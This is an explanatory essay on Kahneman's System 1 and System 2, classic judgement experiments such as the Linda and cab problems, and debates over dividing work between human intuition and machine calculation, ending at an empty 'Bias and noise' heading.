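# System 1, System 2 and the division of work between human intuition and machine calculation

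## What are System 1 and System 2?

System 1 and System 2 are names for two kinds of thinking. System 1 is fast, automatic and nearly effortless. We use it to recognise a friend's face or finish the phrase "bread and ...". System 2 is slow, deliberate and effortful, and the usual example is multiplying 17 by 24 without a calculator. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman (1934–2024), who won a Nobel prize in 2002 for his work on judgement and choice, made the terms famous with *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). Psychologists have many theories that explain thought by two such kinds of processing, which they call dual-process theories.

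The distinction has since spread well beyond psychology. Some writers on artificial intelligence use it to divide work between humans and machines. They argue that humans should keep the intuitive and empathic judgements, and machines should take over reasoning that follows rules and weighs probabilities. How far Kahneman's work supports them depends partly on what he meant by the two systems. His meaning is narrower than the popular version and in places rather different from it.

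### Where the names come from

Kahneman took the idea and the labels from other psychologists. *Old Wine in a New Bottle* (Güss and Powell, 2026) lists the terms researchers have used for the pair, starting with Kant's distinction between knowledge from experience and knowledge prior to it. That is a stretch, because Kant's distinction concerns where knowledge comes from, not how quickly it comes to mind. The modern version of the idea dates from the 1970s, when Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans studied the mistakes people make in logical puzzles. In 1976 they wrote of Type 1 processes, which a person generally cannot observe by looking inward, and Type 2 processes, which are conscious, so the person can give them as the reason for an answer.

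A year later Walter Schneider and Richard Shiffrin made a similar distinction in the study of attention. In their account, automatic processing relies on what a person has learned and stored in long-term memory. Certain inputs trigger it, and it then runs outside the person's control. Controlled processing requires attention, uses up short-term memory and often goes one step at a time, but people can set it up fairly easily for a new situation. Schneider and Shiffrin added that controlled processing helps people acquire automatic processing. Learning to drive is a familiar example.

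In 1999 Keith Stanovich grouped several of these distinctions under the names System 1 and System 2. He described System 1 as automatic, largely unconscious and requiring little mental capacity, and he linked System 2 to the analytic intelligence that psychologists had long measured with tests. Kahneman credits the labels to an article that Stanovich published with Richard West in 2000. Kahneman and Frederick used them in *Representativeness Revisited* (2002) to revise an older theory of mental shortcuts, and Kahneman used them again in his Nobel lecture that December, a 2003 article for economists and his 2011 book. He notes in the book that Stanovich and West by then preferred "Type 1 and Type 2 processes". Some theorists accept that there are two kinds of processing but deny that there are two systems.

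Güss and Powell conclude that all these labels describe very nearly the same thing. Part of their evidence is a language model's comparison of the definitions, but the model worked from paraphrases, which may have removed some of the differences. The labels don't all divide mental processes in the same way. Evans and Wason classified processes by whether a person is conscious of them, and Schneider and Shiffrin by whether the person controls them.

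Kahneman's own test is effort. A person has only so much capacity for mental effort, so two effortful tasks get in each other's way, while an effortless one mixes with almost anything. Kahneman (2003), in *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, gives the example of a driver with a passenger: how well the driver keeps up the conversation is a sensitive measure of how much attention the road demands at that moment. Psychologists have run hundreds of experiments on this plan, giving people two things to do at once and watching which one suffers. The Nobel lecture from which the article grew, Kahneman (2002), in *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, sets out the full contrast roughly like this:

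| | System 1 | System 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | fast | slow |
| Order of work | many things in parallel | one thing after another |
| Control | automatic | deliberate |
| Effort | almost none | considerable |
| Way of connecting ideas | by association | can follow rules |
| Capacity for change | slow to learn, hard to modify | flexible |

The System 1 column also describes seeing, as Kahneman intended. He and Amos Tversky (1937–1996), his partner in the early research, had always pictured intuition as lying somewhere between perception and reasoning. It works like perception, but it can also deal with concepts, with the past and the future, and with things that people put into words. Accessibility, Kahneman's term for how easily a thought comes to mind, runs along a continuum, and practice can move a skill towards the easy end. For example, a chess master looking at a position sees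 what a novice would have to work out.

### Two characters in one mind

In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman presents the two systems as characters in a story, but people who borrow the story often leave out his warning about it. In *Of 2 Minds*, the book's first chapter as reprinted in *Scientific American*, he calls the systems "fictitious characters". He explains that they are not systems in the usual sense of things with interacting parts, and that neither is located in a single region of the brain. The sentence "System 2 calculates products" does not explain how anyone multiplies, in the way that "The butler steals the petty cash" explains where the money went. Kahneman uses it as shorthand for several facts about mental arithmetic: it is voluntary, takes effort, should not be done while turning left through traffic, and is accompanied by wide pupils and a faster heartbeat. He kept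 the characters because readers find a story about agents easier to follow than a list of properties.

System 1 continuously produces impressions, intuitions, impulses and feelings. System 2 usually runs with little effort and accepts nearly all of them with little change. When a person endorses an impression, it becomes a belief, and an endorsed impulse becomes a voluntary action. System 2 works harder when no answer comes to mind (as with 17 × 24), when something surprising happens, or when the person notices that they are about to make a mistake, such as blurting out an insult. Kahneman says System 2 makes the final decision in most cases. However, in a passage included in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Excerpts from Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2016), he describes it as often endorsing or rationalising ideas that came from System 1. For example, a person who dislikes a stranger for looking like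 their dentist will, if asked, find respectable reasons for the dislike and believe them.

People cannot switch off System 1. Kahneman illustrates this with the Müller-Lyer figure, two lines of equal length with fins at their ends, which point inwards on one line and outwards on the other. A reader who measures the lines knows they are equal but still sees one as longer. The reader can only learn to recognise the figure and distrust the impression.

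A wrong judgement therefore takes two failures. In the lecture's example, people judge the distance of a mountain partly by how blurred it looks, so on a hazy day mountains look farther away than they are. That impression is a failing of System 1. The observer knows the day is hazy and could allow for it, but mostly doesn't, which is a separate failing of System 2.

Shane Frederick, Kahneman's co-author on the 2002 chapter, found a puzzle that isolates the second failure. A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. What does the ball cost? Almost everyone thinks of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs *x*, then *x* + (*x* + 1.00) = 1.10, so 2*x* = 0.10 and the ball costs 5 cents. Kahneman reported in the lecture that 47 of 93 Princeton students (50%) and 164 of 293 University of Michigan students (56%) got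 this wrong. By the time of the book, many thousands of students had tried the puzzle. More than half of those at Harvard, MIT and Princeton gave the intuitive answer, and at less selective universities more than 80% failed to check it.

These students can do the sum, so those who answered 10 cents must not have checked, since a check takes a few seconds and rules that answer out. Kahneman attributes this to lack of effort and calls such a System 2 "lazy". He also treated the claim that System 2 "monitors" System 1 as testable. If it is true, interfering with System 2 should cause more errors, so more people should miss the bat-and-ball puzzle if they have to keep a list of words in mind while they answer it. He offered this as a safe prediction in 2003 and did not report the experiment.

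### Answering an easier question

Unlike the 10-cent answer, many of the errors that interested Kahneman come from answering a different question from the one asked. He and Tversky spent the 1970s studying heuristics, mental shortcuts that are useful in general but lead to predictable mistakes in particular cases. Their 1974 review did not define the term, but Kahneman's 2002 chapter with Frederick defined heuristics by a process they share, attribute substitution. A person sets out to assess one attribute of an object (the target attribute) but instead assesses a related one that comes to mind more readily (the heuristic attribute), typically without noticing the swap.

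Kahneman tells of an investment chief who put tens of millions of dollars into Ford shares after visiting a motor show. When asked why, he said the company knew how to make a car. He had answered the easy question of whether he liked Ford's cars instead of the hard one of whether its shares were cheap.

An anecdote cannot establish what went on in the man's head, so the lecture relies on an experiment with three separate groups. The experiment used a sketch of a fictitious graduate student, Tom W., who was bright and orderly, but whose writing was rather dull and who had little sympathy for other people. One group ranked nine fields of study by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each. Another estimated how many students each field had. The researchers had written the sketch so that Tom resembled students in the small fields, and the two sets of answers were therefore negatively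 correlated (−0.65). The third group, graduate students in psychology, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be in each. The instructions told them that the sketch was based on dubious personality tests from Tom's schooldays, which gave them good reason to rely on the size of the fields instead. Their rankings of likelihood nevertheless matched the rankings of resemblance almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.97.

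The best-known example of the same kind is the Linda problem. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, worried as a student about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second. This is wrong because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second description can't be more probable than the first. This is the conjunction rule, P(A and B) ≤ P(B). The students' answer would make sense if the question were which description Linda resembles more.

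Tversky and Kahneman considered that the students might have taken "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who is not a feminist", as a listener might in conversation, in which case they made no mistake. They tested this in several ways. When 119 new students rated each statement separately on a nine-point scale, which gave them less reason to read a contrast into the words, 82% still gave the feminist bank teller the higher rating. When the plain option was reworded as a bank teller "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", the error rate fell to 57%. When the question left out the word "probable" and asked which statement the students would bet on to win $10, 56% chose the feminist bank teller.

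So the wording accounts for some of the errors, but most of them remained when it was changed. Training helped more. Of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the mistake on the rating scale. Expertise in the subject did not help. When the two researchers gave practising physicians a similar problem about a patient's symptoms, the physicians broke the rule 91% of the time on average. One of the Linda respondents accepted the rule afterwards and said, "I thought you only asked for my opinion."

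### The cab problem and the rules of probability

Another of Kahneman and Tversky's problems, which unlike Linda's requires numbers, shows most clearly what it means to reason consistently with the rules of probability. A cab hits someone at night and drives off. In that city, 85% of the cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness identifies the cab as blue, and tests show that the witness gets the colour right 80% of the time in such conditions. How probable is it that the cab was blue?

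Most people put it at about 80%, according to LitCharts' *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, a study guide that summarises Kahneman's chapter on the problem. Futility Closet's *The Taxicab Problem* (2019) gives a looser account of the original answers, with most above 50% and some above 80%. Either way they are too high. There are two ways in which the witness could come to report a blue cab:

- The cab was blue and the witness saw it correctly. The probability is 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.12.
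- The cab was green and the witness mistook it. The probability is 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.17.

The witness therefore reports blue with probability 0.12 + 0.17 = 0.29, and the cab really is blue in 0.12 of that 0.29:

P(blue, given the report) = 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.17) ≈ 0.41

This is Bayes' rule, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. The base rate is 15%, the share of the city's cabs that are blue. The testimony raises the probability that the cab was blue from 15% to 41%, but it is still more likely to have been green. For blue and green to be equally likely, the witness would have to be right 85% of the time, which is also the share of cabs that are green.

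The common answer of 80% just repeats the reliability of the witness, which looks like another substitution. Kahneman gives a simpler example of a neglected base rate in the book's introduction. He describes a shy, tidy man with a passion for detail and asks whether the man is more likely to be a librarian or a farmer. People say librarian without considering that the United States has more than twenty male farmers for every male librarian.

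Judgements of probability are coherent when they fit together as the rules of probability require, which is a weaker standard than accuracy. Tversky and Kahneman note that, outside games of chance and random samples, probability theory only limits how one person's probabilities may relate to each other, without determining how likely an event is. In the cab problem, Bayes' rule gives 41% to anyone who accepts that 15% of the cabs are blue and that the witness is right 80% of the time. Someone with reason to think that blue cabs do most of the night driving should start from a figure above 15%, and will reach a higher but equally coherent answer. If the test of the witness was badly done, a correct calculation will still give a wrong number.

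People are also less blind to base rates than the cab problem might suggest. Kahneman calls the neglect of base rates a fragile finding in one of his best-known designs, where the instructions state the base rates. The finding is robust when people have to rank many outcomes and think of the base rates for themselves, as in the Tom W. problem. His lecture cites other researchers who found that people reason statistically more often about games of chance than about individual personalities, and use base rates more when an experimenter tells them to think like statisticians. His explanation is that people who accept a rule will apply it if it comes to mind in time.

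In Kahneman's account, System 2 can follow the rules of probability if the person knows them, remembers them and makes the effort. But he notes that the rules people apply when they reason deliberately are sometimes false, and that people usually stop too soon when they deliberately correct a first impression, because the impression acts as an anchor.

### What Kahneman puts in System 1

Kahneman writes that System 1 is "generally very good at what it does," although the puzzles show its mistakes. Its picture of familiar situations is accurate, and its short-term predictions usually are too. Kahneman compares his interest in error to a medical textbook's interest in disease, which does not deny that most people are healthy most of the time. Questioning every impression would be unbearably tedious, and System 2 is far too slow to take over routine decisions.

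Some intuitions are more than adequate. The book's introduction repeats a story from the psychologist Gary Klein about a fire commander who ordered his men out of a burning house, without knowing why, moments before the floor fell in. He realised later that the fire had been too quiet and his ears too hot. The fire was centred in the basement beneath them. Following Herbert Simon, who studied chess masters, Kahneman explains this kind of intuition as recognition. After long practice, a cue in the situation calls up a stored answer, much as a two-year-old sees a dog and says "doggie". Not every confident professional has this skill. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) argues that it depends on an environment regular enough to predict and a real chance to learn its regularities.

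Kahneman uses the phrase "division of labor" for an arrangement within one person's mind. He says it saves effort and works well most of the time because System 1 is so good at what it does. The two kinds of thinking are also closely connected. Both are active whenever a person is awake, System 2 gets most of its material from System 1, and tasks pass from slow to fast thinking over years of practice. The passage does not discuss two separate workers, one with only the fast abilities and the other with only the slow ones. Handing System 2's share to a machine would split what Kahneman described as a unit, so it needs a further argument.

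Kahneman also assigns System 1 a more mixed set of abilities than the word "intuition" suggests. Some involve reading other people. The book's first example of fast thinking is seeing at a glance that a woman in a photograph is angry, and sensing that she is about to shout something unkind. Kahneman adds hearing hostility in a voice, noticing a hint of irritation in a spouse on the telephone, and grasping the nuances of a social situation. But the same list includes judging which of two objects is farther away, answering 2 + 2, reading billboards, steering a car along an empty road and, for a chess master, finding a strong move. All of these happen quickly and without effort. The 2003 article describes System 1 as often emotionally charged, but some of its abilities, such as answering 2 + 2, need not involve any feeling.

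The examples of System 2 also include social tasks, such as monitoring whether one's own behaviour suits the company and using self-control to stay polite when angry. Other examples are filling out a tax form and checking a logical argument.

Kahneman never equates System 1 with empathy, but he comes nearest to it in a story from his time as a graduate student. A psychotherapy teacher warned the class about a kind of patient who describes how a string of clinicians misunderstood and failed him, but who has quickly seen that the new therapist is different. The therapist will feel strong sympathy for him and be convinced of being able to help. The teacher told the students to throw such a patient out of the office, because he was most likely a psychopath and they could not help him. Many years later, a leading authority on psychopathy told Kahneman that the advice was sound. Kahneman compares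 the story to the Müller-Lyer lines. The sympathy would come from System 1, and the students could no more prevent it than they could see the lines as equal. The teacher was warning them only about a strong attraction to a patient with that particular history, not about their feelings toward patients in general.

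## Why would the two systems suggest leaving intuition to people and calculation to machines?

Anyone who wants to turn Kahneman's distinction into a rule for sharing work between people and machines has to add further claims, about what machines do well and about who should do what. Writers seldom state all of these claims together. In full, the division-of-labour argument has four premises and a conclusion:

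1. People are at their best in System 1 thinking, which includes intuition and a feeling for other people.
2. Machines work like a tireless System 2. They follow rules and calculate probabilities, and they never skip a check out of laziness.
3. Work separates into intuitive tasks and calculating tasks, and a machine can take over the second kind without changing the first.
4. Each task should go to whichever side does it better.
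5. Therefore people should keep the intuitive and empathic judgements, and machines should take the reasoning that follows rules and weighs probabilities.

The first three premises are empirical, so evidence could count against any of them, including premise 3, which people usually leave unstated. Premise 4 is a principle for allocating work, so someone could accept the other three and still reject it, perhaps because they believe only a human judge should send anyone to prison.

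Kahneman doesn't give enough support for Premise 1, because his evidence compares fast and slow thinking in people, not people with machines. Someone who is better at reading faces than at long division may still be worse at reading faces than a machine.

Comparative advantage, an idea from economics, gives a partial reason to divide the work this way. Suppose that in an hour a machine can make 100 forecasts or hold 20 interviews, while a person can make 2 forecasts or hold 10 interviews. The machine is better at both, but each interview it holds takes time in which it could have made 5 forecasts, while the person could have made only a fifth of a forecast in the time an interview takes. The two therefore get more done if the person does the interviewing. This holds only while machine time is scarce. If a firm can run a second copy of the machine for less than the person's wages, it no longer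 has this reason to leave the interviews to the person.

Premise 2 comes from experience with older computers. The essayist in MIT Technology Review's *Intelligent Machines* likes his electronic calculator because it is accurate and his brain is not. He thinks about the problem and how to attack it, and the calculator does the dreary arithmetic. This is sensible, but choosing a method is often slow and deliberate, so he still does a good part of the System 2 work.

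### Fitts's list

Engineers were comparing people with machines in this way long before anyone spoke of System 1. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the design of air traffic control, which included a list of what people did better than the machines of the day and what machines did better. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint its eleven statements, which come to this:

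| People did better at | Machines did better at |
| --- | --- |
| detecting faint light or sound | reacting fast, and applying great force smoothly |
| perceiving patterns in light or sound | repetitive, routine tasks |
| improvising and working flexibly | holding information briefly, then erasing it |
| long-term storage of many facts, and recalling the relevant ones | deductive reasoning, including computation |
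| inductive reasoning | doing many different things at once |
| exercising judgement | |

Deductive reasoning works out what follows from a general rule, and inductive reasoning infers a general rule from cases. A designer who takes the list literally automates whatever machines do better and gives the rest to the human operator.

The idea that people judge and machines compute is older than Kahneman's account of System 1 and System 2, and the two fit together only loosely. Fitts and his colleagues credited people with judgement and machines with computation, which resembles the split between the two systems. But they also credited people with flexibility, which Kahneman put in System 2, and machines with doing many things at once, which he put in System 1.

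Fitts's group put "present-day machines" in the heading of both columns and warned that nobody could foresee what engineers would build later. The warning was sound, because they reported that nobody had built a machine that could reason inductively, and machine learning now does this routinely by extracting patterns from examples. Computers also took over the storage of facts.

By 1962 Fitts himself thought that making the list had been "trivial and somewhat misleading". He had also reasoned that if psychologists fully understood how a person does something, they would have a model of it, and engineers could presumably build a machine to do the same. On this view, the human column lists abilities that psychologists cannot yet explain, and it should shrink as they learn more.

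### Experts who no longer follow rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, who worked on the mathematics of decision-making, thought that one human ability would stay out of reach of any machine that follows rules. They argued this in *Mind over Machine* (1986) and again about a decade later. Their *From Socrates to Expert Systems* describes five stages through which an adult learns a skill: novice, advanced beginner, competent, proficient and expert.

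A novice driver follows a rule such as changing to second gear at ten miles an hour. The advanced beginner also listens to the engine, which no rule describes exactly. With more experience, drivers notice more than they can attend to, so the competent driver chooses a plan and feels responsible when it goes wrong. The proficient driver senses on a wet bend that the car is going too fast but still has to work out whether to brake, while the expert slows down without having to work it out.

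The beginner therefore resembles a computer more than the expert does. Dreyfus and Dreyfus call the reasoning of the first three stages "calculative rationality". They thought it explained the weakness of expert systems, which engineers built in the 1970s and 1980s by interviewing specialists and coding the rules they gave. According to the brothers, experts normally follow no rules, so an expert who has to state some falls back on those learned in school. The program then applies a beginner's rules very quickly, which makes it competent at best.

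Their most striking evidence is an experiment on Julio Kaplan, an international master at chess. Stuart Dreyfus had him add up numbers, read aloud at about one a second, while he played at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master. Kaplan more than held his own over a series of games. By Kahneman's two-task test, a master's chess seems to need little of the effort that addition takes. But the experiment tested only one player, against a weaker opponent, and the essay does not report how much better he would have played without the numbers.

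The brothers also wrote that computers could not rival the experts in any field where people have years of experience. IBM's Deep Blue soon proved them wrong in chess, beating the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by calculating. Their explanation of why it is hard to copy an expert's rules may still be right, but it applies to programs that engineers write from rules. It gives no reason to think that a machine must fail if it learns from thousands of cases, which is how Dreyfus and Dreyfus say people become experts.

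The psychologist Fernand Gobet objected that chess masters do analyse and search ahead, contrary to what the brothers had claimed. Dreyfus and Rousse (2018), in *Commentary on Fernand Gobet's (2018) "The Future of Expertise"*, reply that the brothers' book says experts do without problem-solving only "when things are proceeding normally". The book also has a section on deliberative rationality, in which an expert with time to spare examines an intuition and tries to improve it. A chess master may calculate a sequence of moves to reach a position he can judge by intuition. The reply answers Gobet, but it makes premise 3 harder to defend, because the master's calculation and intuition are steps in one piece of thinking, and nobody could hand the calculation to a machine without deciding how it should inform the intuition.

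### The version for managers

Business writers have since applied the idea to offices. In *Artificial intelligence and the future of work*, Jarrahi (2018) says that complexity, uncertainty and equivocality make an organisation's decisions hard. Complexity means that there is a lot of information to process, and he thinks AI can extend what people do here. Uncertainty is a lack of necessary information, and equivocality means that there are several conflicting readings of the same situation. For these two he recommends people's "holistic, intuitive approach". He wants AI to augment human decision-makers, not replace them. Deloitte's *Cognitive collaboration* makes the same general point, treating human and machine intelligence as complementary strengths.

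Jarrahi assigns uncertainty to people, whereas the conclusion above assigns probabilities to machines. The two agree only if some kinds of uncertainty can be calculated and others cannot. In Kahneman's cab problem, the share of blue cabs and the reliability of the witness are both known, so a machine can calculate the answer. A firm entering a market that has never existed has no such figures. Jarrahi's proposal is plausible for the firm if intuition does better than calculation when the figures are missing. That is an empirical claim, and a manager's confidence is not enough to establish it.

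Ming-Hui Huang and Roland Rust, who study service industries, treat the boundary between human and machine work as temporary. In *Artificial Intelligence in Service* (2018) they distinguish four kinds of intelligence that service work needs, and expect machines to acquire them in the order mechanical, analytical, intuitive and empathetic. They argue that employees' intuitive and empathetic skills become more valuable as machines take over analysis. But they expect machines to eventually acquire those skills too, which they call a fundamental threat to human employment. Someone who accepts their forecast could follow the division-of-labour argument today but would have to abandon it once premise 1 stopped being true.

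In *Machine, Platform, Crowd* (2017), Andrew McAfee and Erik Brynjolfsson use Kahneman's two systems to argue against the "standard partnership", in which computers do the arithmetic and record-keeping and people exercise judgement. System 1 is prone to bias, System 2 often just finds reasons for what System 1 has already suggested, and formulas frequently predict better than experienced people do. They recommend that companies give many judgements and forecasts to algorithms and sometimes keep people as a common-sense check. Where human judgement does add something, a company can turn it into a number and feed it to the algorithm. They draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same psychology, mainly because they doubt premise 1.

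### Tasks that machines ought not to have

All of these writers base their advice on ability, so a sufficiently good machine would change it. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wanted a limit that would still hold as machines improved. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. He was alarmed that people confided in it and that others hailed it as the start of automated therapy. In 1976 he published *Computer Power and Human Reason: From Judgment to Calculation*. SSRC's *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarises his distinction between deciding, which is computational and can ultimately be automated by a programmer, and choosing, which is the product of judgement and can take account of emotions.

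Weizenbaum granted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and may even get some of them right, but always on "bases no human being should be willing to accept" (quoted by Berry in *The Limits of Computation*). Angus (1979), in *Wisdom and Machines*, quotes his conclusion that the limits of computers are a matter of "oughts". His next sentence is less absolute. Because nobody yet knows how to make computers wise, he wrote, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom." The word "now" leaves open whether computers should be given such tasks if somebody learns how to make them wise.

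Weizenbaum's third concern is responsibility. He wrote in 1972 that when a machine makes the decision, no person is responsible for it any longer, and nobody has a basis for challenging it. This worry has little to do with whether people or machines judge better.

In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, the Stanford computer scientist Bruce Buchanan (1976) finds two premises in the book's argument. The first is that it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons. The second is that computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore whatever in human experience language cannot describe. On Buchanan's reading, it follows that nobody should give computers tasks that call for understanding and empathy. Buchanan replies that the first premise is hard to apply, since we sometimes want to treat people as anonymous, as when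 we count votes. He adds that the conclusion, taken to its extreme, would mean preferring the worst human decision-maker to the best program.

His own remedy for the problem of responsibility is a competent manager who understands the basis of a program's decisions and stays able and willing to override them. Programmers can help by building programs that display their line of reasoning. He thought that Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, had put the matter better in 1964 when he advised giving to man "the things which are man's" and to the computer the things that are the computer's. Wiener's advice does not explain how to tell which things belong to each.

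Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) revives Weizenbaum's claim that however intelligent machines become, some acts of thought "ought to be attempted only by humans". In *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier reaches a similar conclusion by separating decisions about facts from decisions about values. If an AI were demonstrably better than a doctor at diagnosing cancer from a test, he writes, you would choose the AI immediately. He expects the same to happen with factual tasks in general, as it did in chess. For a time, a good player with a good computer could beat either alone, but eventually the best computer beat them all. He thinks immigration policy is different because it has no single right answer and depends on what a society values.

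Most real decisions contain both parts, but Schneier's line can run through the middle of one. Suppose a program gives a probability *p* that a tumour is malignant. Let *M* be the harm of leaving a malignant tumour in place and *N* the harm of a needless operation. Operating is the better choice when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *N*, which means when

*p* > *N* / (*M* + *N*)

If the patient considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as a needless operation, the threshold is 1/10. If the two seem equally bad, it is 1/2. The program can supply *p*, and a patient who dreads surgery may reasonably set a different threshold from one who dreads cancer. This division is workable but matches System 1 and System 2 poorly, because working out how much one fears an operation can take days of slow, deliberate thought.

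Keith Douglas, a reader who commented on Schneier's essay, asked what we should do when someone claims that a system is better than people at an ethical or political question. Schneier's essay doesn't settle this. Weizenbaum's position does, because he objected to a machine's verdict even when it was correct, but he then has to explain what is wrong with the basis of a correct verdict. Buchanan complained that on such points Weizenbaum appealed to conscience instead of giving reasons.

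### Giving intuition to the machines

The argument's conclusion also looks less secure if premise 2 is wrong about machines. *Leave Intuition to the Machines*, an article the business school INSEAD published in INSEAD Knowledge after the launch of ChatGPT, compares older AI such as Deep Blue to System 2. It compares machine learning to System 1, because machine learning needs long training on data, then answers almost instantly, and nobody can easily explain how. The article proposes handing both kinds of thinking to machines, while people keep "System 3", its name for the ability to switch between the two.

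The article's example is a manager choosing among many investments. Usually the manager draws up a shortlist by gut feeling. Under the proposal, a large language model, an AI system trained on huge amounts of text, produces a longer shortlist from a wider pool, and conventional software then checks the facts and ranks the candidates. The manager looks for flaws in both the shortlist and the rules, adjusts them, and runs the process again. The article compares the manager to a charioteer with two horses. It also says that people's lead in System 3 may not last.

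Their case for machine intuition depends on how well such systems perform, but the role they leave to people is also a problem. Noticing that a first impression needs checking is already part of System 2's work, and people often fail at it, as they did with the bat-and-ball puzzle. The INSEAD writers mention that researchers disagree about how well people switch between the systems. If people are poor at switching, the proposal gives them the job that Kahneman's evidence suggests they are least suited to.

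### What happens to the work that remains

Sidney Dekker and David Woods (2002), who study safety in complex systems, reject lists that divide tasks between people and machines. The title of their paper, *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, refers to the nickname of Fitts's list, "men are better at, machines are better at". They argue that such lists fail because automation "transforms human practice" and forces people to adapt their skills and routines, so a designer who hands one task to a machine also changes the tasks that stay with people. They suggest asking instead how to make people and machines get along together.

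Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, point out that the lists assume a designer can swap one part for another without side effects. That is possible only if the parts do not interact, and people and machines at work interact all the time. They cite a study of surgical teams in which automating the monitoring of patients on heart bypass created a new job that no designer had planned. The new equipment did not show blood pressure in a form the staff could follow quickly enough. Before each operation, technicians therefore plugged in the cables, labelled and zeroed every channel, chose which channels would appear, and called up the window they wanted, to set up what the staff came to call the "normal" screen.

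The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the best-known version of this point in 1983, when she described the "ironies of automation". A designer who automates most of a job leaves the operator with the tasks that were too hard to automate, and also asks the operator to monitor a machine that was installed because it does the rest more reliably than a person. Monitoring the machine properly takes skill at the job, which the operator no longer needs to practise.

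If intuition grows out of practice at the slow version of a task, as Kahneman and the Dreyfus brothers all held, a junior analyst who leaves the figures to a machine may never develop the senior analyst's feel for them. Experienced people would keep their intuition for a while, but their successors might have less. Neither Dekker and Woods's objection nor Bainbridge's shows how large this loss would be, and it could be small in a job where the intuition does not depend on the calculation.

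De Winter and Dodou defend Fitts against this criticism. They argue that no useful theory includes every variable, and that the list captures the most important regularity in automation, which is that designers automate a function when a machine does it better. A designer has to decide whether to automate something, and advice about teamwork does not answer that question. They also note that the 1951 report anticipated many of the problems that Bainbridge made famous. Fitts's group warned that a pilot who relied too much on the autopilot could lose skill at flying by hand, and urged great caution about assuming that people could monitor a complex machine and take over when it failed.

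They are right that someone has to choose, and comparison is still useful, but the criticism affects what a designer should compare. A hospital considering a program to read its scans could score the program and the radiologists separately on each skill, as a reader of Fitts's list might. It would learn more by using the program in the department for a year, comparing the diagnoses with those of a department without it, and then testing how well the radiologists read scans when the program is down.

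## When does a formula beat an expert, and when is expert intuition reliable?

Psychologists have been comparing experts with formulas for about a century, usually by having both predict the same cases and checking the predictions against what happened. The results bear on the first premise of the division-of-labour argument, that people are at their best when they think intuitively. If the premise is right, experienced people should do well against a formula when judging other people, where a feeling for others ought to help most.

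*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) traces comparisons between experts and formulas back to 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 offenders on parole in Illinois. He took 21 facts about each one, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences, and counted how many of them experts considered good or bad signs. Three prison psychiatrists who also made predictions were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left a sizeable share of the cases undecided. Burgess's count is a simple example of statistical prediction, in which a fixed formula or algorithm produces a forecast from recorded data.

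### Experts against formulas

In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, Paul Meehl, a clinical psychologist at the University of Minnesota, collected about twenty studies that compared experts' predictions with those of a formula. The formula did at least as well as the experts in all but one, and a critic soon pointed out that the exception was a tie.

A 1943 study compared college counsellors' predictions of new students' grades with those of an equation that used only an aptitude test score and the student's high school record. The counsellors had both of those, as well as personality and interest tests, an eight-page form about the student's home and hobbies, and an interview. Their predictions were about as accurate as the equation's for women and less accurate for men.

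A 1941 study compared a 30-item scale, built by a researcher named Wittman, with hospital psychiatrists' forecasts of how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. The scale correctly predicted the outcome for 90% of the patients who went into remission, and the psychiatrists for 52%. For patients who did not improve, the figures were 85% and 49%. But many of the 30 items were psychiatric impressions, including a judgement about the patient's type of character in Freud's scheme. Meehl insisted on distinguishing the kind of information someone has from the way they combine it. Wittman's scale did better, even though some of its information was impressionistic, because it combined the items in a fixed way.

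In 2000, William Grove and four colleagues published a much larger review covering 136 studies of health and human behaviour. They counted a study as a win for the formula or the experts only if the difference in accuracy was at least about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. Kahneman and Klein report that formulas won in 63 studies, experts won in 8, and the other 65 were ties. Grove and Meehl, who described the review before it was published, could find nothing that the eight studies won by experts had in common. The experts' training and experience made little difference. The experts had more information than the formula in most of the studies and never had less.

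Grove and Meehl count a tie as a win for the formula when the formula is cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least twelve times as much as having a supervised clerk apply an equation. The lower cost is a reason to use the formula, but a tie is not evidence that experts judge badly. The review also left out forecasts of things other than people, such as the weather. That excluded weather forecasters, who are among the experts most likely to do well because they find out the next day whether they were right.

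Grove's review stops before 2000, but philosophers have since turned its result into a general principle. In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, Bishop and Trout's Golden Rule of Predictive Modeling is that, given the same evidence, formulas predict social outcomes at least as reliably as experts, and typically more so. They also mention a formula that accounts for 83% of the variation in the auction price of mature Bordeaux and does better than expert tasters. The rule covers only cases where the expert and the formula have the same evidence, and an expert may know something that the formula leaves out.

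### Bias and noise

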